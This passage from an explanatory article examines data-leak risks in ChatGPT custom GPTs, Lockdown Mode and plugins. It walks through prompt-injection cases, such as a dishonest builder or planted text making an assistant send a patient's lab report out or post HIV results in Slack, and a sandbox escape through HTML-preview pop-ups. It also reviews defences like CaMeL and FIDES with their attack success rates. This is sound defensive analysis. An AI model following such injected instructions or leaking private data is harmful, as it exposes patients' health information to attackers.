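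Lockdown Mode blocks the last step of a theft but doesn't stop prompt injection. A saved web page or an uploaded file can still contain planted instructions, and the model may follow them. The health assistant could, for example, tell the patient that a dangerously high cholesterol value is normal, even if no data is stolen.

Users of personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat from a label next to the message box. This helps when someone needs a live search, but a dishonest builder could have the assistant claim that it can't make a booking until the patient turns the mode off.

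OpenAI's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions doesn't mention custom GPT actions. In personal accounts, the general limit on live access to outside services may cover them, but OpenAI doesn't say so. A patient therefore shouldn't rely on Lockdown Mode to stop a lab report from reaching the booking service.

### Apps in Lockdown Mode

Apps are harder to restrict because many people need them for work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that in June, apps on personal accounts in Lockdown Mode could use data already copied to OpenAI but couldn't contact the live service or change anything in it. OpenAI's current wording is less strict. Lockdown Mode now blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", and OpenAI doesn't fully list which actions do.

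In managed workspaces, administrators create a Lockdown Mode role, assign people to it, and choose which apps and actions remain available. If another role allows something that the Lockdown Mode role restricts, the restriction still applies. But turning the mode on doesn't automatically disable every app, so an administrator who leaves a risky one enabled can undo much of the protection.

OpenAI ranks the risks to help administrators choose. A read action retrieves information, while a write action changes something, for example by sending a message.

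| App and action | OpenAI's rating | How data could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing with an untrusted app | High | Even a search can send private search terms to the app's operator |
| Writing with a trusted app when many or unknown people can see the result | High | An attacker may be among those people |
| Writing with a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium | The administrator may be wrong about who can see it |
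| Reading with a trusted app | Medium | The app can supply private data that leaks by another route |
| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | The index can also supply private data, though searching it may need fewer live requests |

Within the medium group, OpenAI considers reading less risky than writing. It doesn't rate any app action as low risk.

The second row shows why trusting the app isn't enough. Suppose an outside contractor plants an instruction that makes ChatGPT post a patient's HIV result in the hospital's Slack workspace, in a channel that includes the contractor. Even if Slack handles the message exactly as it should, the contractor has stolen the result.

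### The bypass through HTML previews

Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT's HTML preview, which displays web pages inside the app. ChatGPT runs each page in a sandbox, a restricted area that should stop the page from reading the app's data or contacting outside servers without the user's consent. The Hacker News reports that the sandbox didn't fully control pop-up windows. A malicious page could open a window that escaped the restrictions and then send out the user's messages.

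An attacker could deliver the page through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT. The builder of a malicious GPT could therefore have stolen conversations from people who had turned on Lockdown Mode to prevent such thefts. The attacker could also use the pop-up to show a fake ChatGPT update and trick the user into installing malware.

In the desktop app, the theft didn't require a click. *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* (Loupia, 2026) identifies the affected program as ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app. The underlying flaw extended beyond the desktop, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026, almost seven weeks before The Hacker News reported it.

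Lockdown Mode's rules left open a way to send data out, so the attack could work without getting a model to break them. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with domain lookups from the code environment. In late October, Parameter Labs described a second flaw in the preview feature. An attacker could use it to take over the account of a person who opened a shared ChatGPT link and clicked the preview.

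OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques, even with Lockdown Mode on.

### Permissions that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and checks the label before the data leaves. This lets it distinguish between a postcode and an HIV result, which neither the domain allowlist nor Lockdown Mode does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this older security method to AI agents.

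For privacy, the most useful label is a set of permitted readers. If *R(x)* is the set of people and services that may read item *x*, two rules are enough:

- When the system combines *x* and *y*, the result has the readers *R(x) ∩ R(y)*, meaning only those permitted to read both.
- The system may send *x* to a group of recipients *C* only if *C ⊆ R(x)*, meaning every recipient is a permitted reader.

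Suppose the patient lets a doctor and the booking service read the postcode, and lets the doctor and the laboratory read the lab report.

| Item | Permitted readers | Send to the booking service? | Send to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Patient, doctor, booking service | Yes | Yes |
| Lab report | Patient, doctor, laboratory | No | Yes |
| Message with both | Patient, doctor | No | Yes |

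An attacker can't avoid the rule by asking for a summary, because a summary of the lab report keeps the report's label. If the booking action's "reason" field mentions the HIV result, the system blocks the request, even though the booking service is on the domain allowlist.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A system can then block an important action, such as sending an email, if the decision to take it depends on an untrusted web page.

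Both kinds of label cause trouble when a language model reads everything in one stream, because software can't easily tell which parts influenced the model's answer. The cautious solution is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the health assistant has read the lab report, even a request that contains only a postcode gets the report's restrictions, so the system blocks an ordinary booking. *Sightline* (2026) calls this unwarranted spread of labels "label creep".

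Someone also has to assign the labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a design in which each sensitive record is labelled with an owner and a list of authorised recipients. The owner can enter these labels by hand, or software can infer them from existing access rules. This could work well for a lab report, but it is harder for a typed message that mentions a postcode, chest pains and a secret kept from a husband, because the patient wants the booking service to see only one of the three.

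### Separating apps with IsolateGPT

Letting each app see less is one way to keep restrictions from spreading. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives every app its own model and memory. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request and passes it to the right app with the data that app needs. Apps can contact each other only through the hub, using requests in a fixed format that the user can approve or refuse.

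The researchers compared IsolateGPT with a similar system that ran all its apps together. They used 1,598 attacks in which an app tried to take control of another app, steal its data or steal data from the system. In the shared system, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning. They didn't test how many people would have ignored the warnings.

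Another test involved no attacker. A user gave details of heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma to an app that booked medical appointments, then asked a different app to book a flight. The shared system sent the medical details to the flight app, whose description included a vague request for personal information. IsolateGPT instead showed a permission prompt, and the user refused. This kept the medical details private, but the user then had to type in the details the airline needed.

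IsolateGPT did as well as the shared system on a set of ordinary tasks. Its extra steps increased the running time by less than 30% for about three-quarters of the queries.

This design would help if the health assistant also had a pharmacy action, because the pharmacy wouldn't automatically see what the patient had told the booking service. But Wu and colleagues excluded attacks within a single app. If a builder's only action asks for the lab report and the patient shares it, isolation doesn't stop the builder from getting it.

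### Fixing the plan in advance with CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses two models to protect an agent's decisions from outside text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not outside data, and writes a program for the task.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails and web pages. It can't use any tools.
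3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data against the security policy.

For the health assistant, the program might find clinics near LS6, pick the one with the earliest appointment and book it. A dishonest clinic could lie about its appointments to be chosen, but it couldn't use its profile to add a step that sends out the lab report, because the privileged model has already written the program and never reads the profile.

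In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns tasks to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They compared unprotected agents, agents that each used CaMeL, and an improved version of CaMeL called multi-CaMeL.

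| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but it may still be vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that stronger attacks, adapted to their targets, have succeeded against every leading model tested.

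The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the way agents communicate. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions for the agent that sent messages. That agent treated its instructions as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels.

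Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate on a set of 112 industrial tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents, which seems too generous given these drops.

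Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data-sharing policies, so they tested only how well a fixed plan resists hijacking, not a rule that stops a lab report from being sent to a booking service.

### Hiding restricted data with FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its main model can change its plan as it goes, but doesn't automatically receive data that would add restrictions to the conversation. FIDES stores that data under a name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the data itself.

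This solves the blocked booking. If the lab report stays in storage, the assistant can send the booking service a postcode that doesn't carry the report's label. The assistant can also ask a quarantined model a narrow question about the report, such as whether the patient needs an urgent appointment. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a policy can allow its use even when the full report must stay hidden.

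Even one bit can reveal an HIV test result. A choice from 3,000 postcode districts could carry more than 11 bits, enough for a hijacked model to encode a diagnosis as a false postcode.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 times against FIDES with the checks off, and never with them on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack.

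| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the work that strict checks would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the stored data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

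Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable under the policy. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a defence against prompt injection should prevent. The same conflict could arise if a patient asked the health assistant to do whatever a clinic's letter said.

The experiment's perfect score is weaker evidence that private data is protected than it seems. Although the policies included confidentiality rules, the researchers hid only untrusted data from the main model, not data that was merely private. FIDES also tracks the data an agent sends, but not everything an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the health assistant contacts an HIV clinic only after a positive test, the request reveals the result even if it contains only a date.

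In Costa and colleagues' paper on FIDES, ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to a language model, which an attacker could confuse, but that doesn't match the design in the paper.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

Several systems from 2026 try to keep this kind of protection without blocking as much legitimate work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and tells the agent about the security rules so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving every action that depends on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user may need to answer one question instead of ten.

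With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human approvals across the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). With o3-mini and no human help, it completed 59.1%, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Fewer approval requests could make people more likely to read each one.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users give general permission to release private data, because whether sharing is safe depends on the situation. A patient might send a lab report to a doctor but not to an employer, so each transfer needs its own decision.

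*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the protection to information that an agent keeps between requests. Its system writes a complete plan before using any tools and saves the results with their labels. If a malicious invoice arrives on Monday, its bank details are still marked as untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday. SPA reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But turning on its checks cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed from 53% to 29%, which is probably too large a loss for most users.

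Other researchers are working on label creep. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that reads sensitive material in a separate branch of the conversation, so the main conversation can keep using its tools. *Sightline* tries to identify which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In its tests on AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than the alternatives and kept the labels on almost all the data involved in attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check CaMeL's policies in advance.

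### Adapting these designs to a malicious builder

Costa and colleagues assume that an agent's system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues also exclude attacks hidden in them. This assumption is reasonable when a company builds an agent for its own staff. In a public custom GPT, a stranger writes both the instructions and the schema, so their systems would trust text that a dishonest builder controls.

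Suppose the health assistant's instructions tell it to attach the lab report to every booking. CaMeL's privileged model would treat this as part of the job and write a program that sends the report, and the interpreter would run it as written. CaMeL's fixed plan would not prevent this theft, because it protects the program from outsiders and the instruction to send the report is already in the program.

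The rule about permitted readers could still stop the transfer, as long as the builder can't set the readers. But Prudentia's policy also allows an agent to send data to someone who isn't a permitted reader if the decision to send it came from a trusted source. This lets a user deliberately email a private document to someone new, but it would also let the agent send the lab report if the builder's instructions count as trusted.

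Labelling the builder's instructions as untrusted would close that gap, but the whole conversation would then count as untrusted from the first message. The assistant would have to ask the patient to approve even a simple booking. Hiding the instructions from the model would avoid this, but then the custom GPT would be little more than ordinary ChatGPT.

A better approach would be to divide the authority so that the builder's instructions could determine what the assistant does, while the patient and OpenAI decide who may read each piece of data. Those restrictions would apply even to trusted instructions. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality rule doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself but does limit what an attack can achieve. It would limit a dishonest builder in the same way.

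SPA comes closest to this, because Girrens and Wang assume that outside tools and their descriptions may be malicious. In an optional mode based on an earlier system called ACE, the planning model chooses the kind of tool it needs from the user's request alone and receives the descriptions of the available tools only after finishing the plan. A builder therefore couldn't use a field's description to ask for an HIV result. But the system often failed to match the planned tool to a real one. SPA also requires trust in whoever configures the security policies, which for a custom GPT would have to be OpenAI rather than the builder.

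The patient would still have to choose the permitted readers carefully, because the labels can't restrict how the data is used once it reaches the booking service's server.

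## Plugins, the replacement for custom GPTs

OpenAI wants builders to replace their custom GPTs with plugins, which package skills, apps or both. A skill is a reusable set of instructions and files for a task. Actions will disappear along with custom GPTs, and plugins from strangers have to pass more checks than custom GPTs before the public can find them. But plugins can reach a user's email and files, and ChatGPT can use an installed plugin without the user selecting it.

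### When custom GPTs stop working

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on every ChatGPT plan, but not all on the same day, and it has already changed one of the dates. In October, it gave workspaces with an approved deferral until 11 February 2027. Januschewsky (2026), in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, checked OpenAI's FAQ on 7 December and found that this date had moved to 28 February. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a Comms With AI guide last checked on 4 December, also gives 28 February.

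| Where the builder made the GPT | Creating new GPTs | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | No longer possible | 11 December 2026 |
| Affected Enterprise workspace | Ended on 26 October 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Enterprise workspace with an approved deferral | Ended on 26 October 2026 | 28 February 2027 |
| FedRAMP workspace | Still possible | 28 February 2027 |
| Business or Edu workspace | Depends on the workspace | 11 December 2026, unless the workspace's own notice gives another date |

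According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, public GPTs from affected Enterprise workspaces follow the Enterprise retirement schedule, even for people who open them from a personal account. Access to a public GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it.

After the retirement date, GPTs and their pages will no longer open, but past conversations with them will stay in the user's history. This should end the trick behind "Plus 5.6", the fake model that Huntress found at a genuine ChatGPT address, although criminals can still misuse shared conversations. The retirement won't delete data that actions have already sent to outside servers.

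### What migration moves

A builder can migrate a GPT from the "My GPTs" page once OpenAI has enabled the feature for the account. ChatGPT then creates a plugin from the last published version.

| Part of the GPT | After migration |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Become a skill |
| Knowledge files | Become the plugin's reference files |
| Connected apps | Become apps in the plugin |
| Actions | Don't move |
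| Chosen model | Doesn't move |
| Sharing settings and public link | Don't move, and the plugin starts private |
| Unpublished changes | Don't move |

The health assistant could therefore still explain cholesterol values but no longer book appointments. To restore booking, the company would need an app that uses the MCP standard. It could run the app's server itself or host it on ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's service for publishing websites and apps.

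An honest company can take the opportunity to remove fields it doesn't need when it rebuilds the connection. But a developer in a hurry might copy the old fields into the new app, including the "reason" field that could carry a patient's HIV result.

Before migrating the GPT, the company should delete any real patient records it uploaded to the knowledge files as sample material. Otherwise, ChatGPT would copy them into the plugin. The original GPT also becomes read-only after migration, so the company could no longer remove the records from it, while users could keep opening it until the retirement date.

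### How data travels through a plugin

Suppose the company rebuilds the health assistant as a plugin, with a skill for explaining results and an app for booking appointments. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, people can find plugins in a directory that shows each one's skills, apps and setup requirements. The patient's data would then travel as follows:

1. The patient installs the plugin. In a company workspace, an administrator can install it for everyone.
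2. The patient signs in to the booking service and grants it permissions. Some apps need no sign-in, and others use a connection that an administrator has set up.
3. The patient asks ChatGPT a question, and ChatGPT judges that the plugin is relevant. The patient can also choose the plugin by typing @ and its name.
4. The model picks one of the app's tools and fills in the fields.
5. ChatGPT asks for approval if the settings require it, then sends the request to the app's server.
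6. The server's reply becomes part of the conversation.

Installing a plugin doesn't by itself give it access to anything. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that an app is still limited to what the user has permission to do in the outside service. OpenAI also keeps the user's sign-in token out of the text the model reads, so a hijacked model can't repeat the token in an answer, though it may still be able to use the app that the token unlocks.

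The third step is the biggest change from custom GPTs. A patient who opened the health assistant knew it was using a third party's instructions, but someone who installed the plugin in March might not be thinking about it in December. If they ask for a cholesterol check during a chat about a divorce and HIV treatment, ChatGPT could bring in the plugin without the @ mention that a custom GPT needed, and the booking request could draw on the whole chat.

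Approval prompts might catch an overly detailed request, but they depend on a setting. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists four options for ordinary conversations:

| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information from the app |
| Allow low-risk actions | Anything it considers low-risk |
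| Allow all actions | Anything the app offers, though only some apps have this setting |

The developer labels each tool as read-only or not. A search for HIV specialists near LS6 changes nothing on the booking service's server, so it would normally count as a read action. With the second setting, ChatGPT could send the search without asking, even though it reveals what the patient is looking for. Custom GPTs had the same weakness with GET requests.

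OpenAI's rules are meant to narrow this gap but don't close it. Developers must label anything that sends data "outside the current boundary" as a write action. OpenAI's examples are posting messages, sending emails and uploading files. A strict reading would cover every search, since each one sends search terms to a server. But developers must also mark tools that only retrieve data as read-only, so most searches will probably keep that label.

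The June whitepaper also stated that write operations in custom MCP apps always require the user's confirmation. OpenAI's newer help page describes settings that approve some actions automatically, so users and administrators should check their settings rather than rely on the whitepaper.

### Who controls the plugin and what it can use

The plugin gives the user less control over when a third party's instructions come into play, but usually more over account access.

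| | Custom GPT | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the moment of use | The user opens the GPT or brings it in with @ | ChatGPT when it judges the plugin relevant, or the user with @ |
| Conversation it can draw on | The chat with the GPT, or an existing chat if the user typed @ | Whatever chat the user has open |
| Saved memory | Not available | Probably available |
| Account permissions | For actions, none, the builder's key or the user's own account | The user's own account, a shared workspace connection or none |
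| Who operates the server | For actions, whoever runs the address the builder picked | The outside service, the plugin's developer or the user's company, sometimes on OpenAI's hosting |

OpenAI has a clear rule against custom GPTs using saved memory, but it is less clear what applies to skills. The best evidence is OpenAI's description of temporary chats. The personalised version can use both memory and plugins, so both can be available in the same chat. A skill is text that the model reads with the rest of the conversation, so it could probably include instructions for the model to put a diagnosis saved in memory into a request.

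OpenAI may limit this in other ways. In late 2025, ChatGPT could not use memory after using a connected app, though Radware found that it could still use a connected app after using memory. Until OpenAI gives a clear answer, the safest assumption is that a skill can use saved memory. A patient who wants to use the health plugin without memory should turn memory off in the settings, because unpersonalised temporary chats also exclude plugins.

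A skill without an app has no server of its own. According to the whitepaper, skills don't authorise access to outside systems unless the plugin pairs them with something that can reach those systems. But a malicious skill might not need its own app if the patient has already connected Gmail. It could include an instruction for the model to use that connection, and the patient's approval setting for Gmail would then matter more than anything in the skill's plugin.

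### What developers may collect

OpenAI's developer documentation, *Plugins*, sets rules for the servers behind public plugins. Several of these rules address practices that researchers found among custom GPTs in 2024.

| Practice among custom GPTs | Rule for public plugins |
|---|---|
| Fields that take the user's whole message | No full chat histories or broad "just in case" fields, though a short description of what the user wants is allowed if it helps |
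| Requests for passwords and API keys | Not allowed |
| Advertising actions | Not allowed |
| Identifiers that can link a user's requests | No tracking or profiling unless the developer discloses it, limits it and gives users meaningful control |
| Missing or vague privacy policies | A policy must state what data the developer collects, why, who receives it, how long the developer keeps it and what control users have |

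Healthy Chef, the recipe GPT that sent users' whole queries to an advertiser, would break at least two of these rules.

The rules on health data are stricter still. Developers may not collect protected health information, the US legal term for patient data held by clinics, insurers and certain other organisations. If a clinic ran the booking app, this could rule out the app's use of a lab report. Developers may collect other personal data that the law treats as sensitive only if the tool strictly needs it, the user gives legally adequate consent, and the developer prominently explains the collection before or as it happens. In Europe, a "reason" field that asks about chest pains would probably have to meet these conditions.

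Even requesting a postcode might conflict with OpenAI's guidance. OpenAI tells developers to use the approximate location that ChatGPT can supply through a controlled channel, rather than request a city or precise location in a tool's fields. But the company asking for the postcode might have a good argument, because a patient may want an appointment somewhere other than where they are.

Developers also must not write descriptions that encourage ChatGPT to use a tool more broadly than the user's request calls for. Similar advice was only a best practice for custom GPTs. The rule matters more for plugins because the description can affect whether ChatGPT uses the plugin at all.

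### Public review and the Verified badge

Developers who submit a public plugin must verify their identity or their connection to the business they represent. If the plugin requires a login, they must give OpenAI a working demo account with sample data. They must also justify the labels on each tool, and OpenAI lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection.

This process is more demanding than the GPT Store check, which "Thief" passed after Rehberger removed a few suspicious words. It should stop some careless developers and discourage criminals who don't want to identify themselves. But a demonstration account doesn't show a reviewer what the server does with patients' details. OpenAI can remove an approved plugin for a violation, but only after someone notices it.

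Some plugins also display an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which shows that OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. The company warns that the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review. A reliable and useful booking service can still keep every lab report it receives, though a patient could easily take "verified" to mean that it handles those reports safely.

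Custom apps that a company adds to its own workspace don't get this review. OpenAI says it doesn't verify them and that companies should add one only if they know and trust the underlying service. OpenAI does block known malicious domains, screen prompts from these apps and check actions that can change data. Even so, the whitepaper advises organisations to treat anything sent to a custom app's server as shared with an outside party.

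### Permissions in a workspace

A hospital can control access to a plugin and to the apps inside it separately. It could make the health plugin available to all staff but let only receptionists use the booking app. Doctors could then use the skill to explain results but not send booking requests through the plugin.

By default, members of an Enterprise workspace can use plugins, but they can't upload them or create ones that use MCP servers. An employee therefore can't build a plugin that sends colleagues' data to a private server unless an administrator has changed these settings. Members need further permissions to share a plugin with colleagues or publish it in the workspace's directory.

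The separation works less well for a plugin that contains only skills. If an administrator turns on such a plugin, marking it as disabled for one role doesn't stop eligible people in that role from using it. A hospital therefore can't rely on the role setting to keep a set of instructions within one department.

For many apps, administrators can also choose which read and write actions to allow. To limit what an app can gain after approval, they can block any actions the developer adds later, or allow only new read actions. Changes are harder to control if a company imports a catalogue of plugins from GitHub, because the catalogue can update every day and a changed skill could reach staff before anyone has read it.

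Some controls go down to the content that an app can reach, but they have gaps:

| Service | What administrators can restrict | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Whole shared drives, and personal drives separately | They can't exclude a single folder or file |
| Outlook | Messages with chosen sensitivity labels | ChatGPT doesn't separately check labels inside attachments |
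| Microsoft Teams | Chosen teams and their channels | Ordinary one-to-one and group chats remain available |

If a colleague emailed a lab report as a confidential attachment to an unlabelled message, the Outlook control might therefore let ChatGPT read it.

The "Manage domains" setting limits which email accounts people can connect to an app, based on the account's domain. People used to custom GPTs may confuse it with the domain allowlist for actions, which limits which servers can receive data. Leaving the actions allowlist empty blocks every server, but leaving the "Manage domains" list empty allows accounts from any domain.

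Enterprise customers can also ask OpenAI to stop employees from connecting work accounts to a personal ChatGPT workspace. This would prevent a doctor from linking the hospital's mailbox to a ChatGPT account the hospital can't supervise. The block covers only supported apps and doesn't disconnect accounts already linked.

### Real accounts and tasks that run unattended

These controls matter because plugins can reach much more data. The health assistant could leak a lab report the patient had uploaded and whatever they had typed. A plugin connected to Gmail and Google Drive may be able to reach years of letters from clinics, employers and banks. The app can't exceed the user's own permissions, but those usually cover the user's entire mailbox.

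Combining apps can also give an assistant both access to private data and a way to send it out. If a hospital plugin can read Google Drive and post in Slack, an instruction planted in a single document could make it post a patient's results in a Slack channel that an outside contractor can read.

The new format probably gives someone who just wants an appointment more protection from a dishonest builder, because builders have to reveal their identity to OpenAI and follow stricter rules on data collection. For a doctor who connects a work mailbox, prompt injection becomes the greater danger, because anyone can send the doctor an email.

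Automation also removes the user's attention as a safeguard. ChatGPT can run a task on a schedule, such as checking for updates every hour. Some plugins can also start a task in response to an event, such as a change to a document or a reply in a thread. Enterprise workspaces also have team tasks, which colleagues manage together and which can post results in Slack.

An outsider may be able to start such a task. Suppose a receptionist has ChatGPT look up the patient and draft an answer whenever someone replies in an appointments thread. Anyone who can reply can then trigger the task and supply some of the text that ChatGPT reads. Radware's simplest ZombieAgent attack didn't run until the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, but if an hourly task reads new messages, the attacker only has to send one.

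Approval prompts help only if the task stops until somebody answers. A receptionist who wants drafts ready by morning has good reason to choose a setting with fewer prompts, but an unattended task needs more of them. It would be safer to let the task read the thread and save a draft, but not send messages or open other patients' files.

Team tasks can also use a shared connection, so colleagues don't each have to link an account. The connected account then determines what the task can read. If that account belongs to a manager, the results could include information that some team members wouldn't normally see. A dedicated account with access to only the necessary files would reduce this risk.

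In Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, plugins can contain hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at fixed moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. A malicious hook would therefore run without the model having to follow any instructions. OpenAI recommends that organisations check which commands a hook runs, which credentials it needs and which network destinations it contacts. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT currently reads a plugin's reference files but doesn't run its scripts, so those chats are less exposed.

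### Workspace agents

OpenAI's other successor to custom GPTs, meant for teams, is the workspace agent, an assistant that a company sets up for its own staff. According to the software company FormWise, these agents have more integrations than custom GPTs but remain inside ChatGPT, and every user needs a ChatGPT account. Strangers are therefore less likely to come across a workspace agent than a public GPT.

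But the app permission settings for ordinary conversations don't apply to workspace agents. The agent's builder decides which app actions are available and when the agent asks users for approval, as OpenAI explains in its guidance for administrators. Builders of custom GPTs could similarly let users turn off an action's prompts by marking it as not consequential. A workspace agent's builder is usually a colleague, which makes theft less likely, but a careless colleague can still give an agent too much freedom with patients' data.

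### Google's Gems

Google also plans to replace Gems, its custom versions of the Gemini assistant, with skills. According to Comms With AI, Google has said the change will happen no earlier than 1 March 2027 for companies and 1 June for education customers, so reports that Gems will retire in March 2027 are slightly too definite. Gems still work, although Google moved them to the Gemini app's settings on 17 November 2026.

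The guide found no similar retirement planned for Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude, but both now accept skill files. Google and Microsoft build their skills on the same file format, SKILL.md, so a company or a dishonest builder could move instructions from one assistant to another with little rewriting. The permissions wouldn't move with the file, so a skill that had no access to private data in one assistant might have access to a connected mailbox in another.
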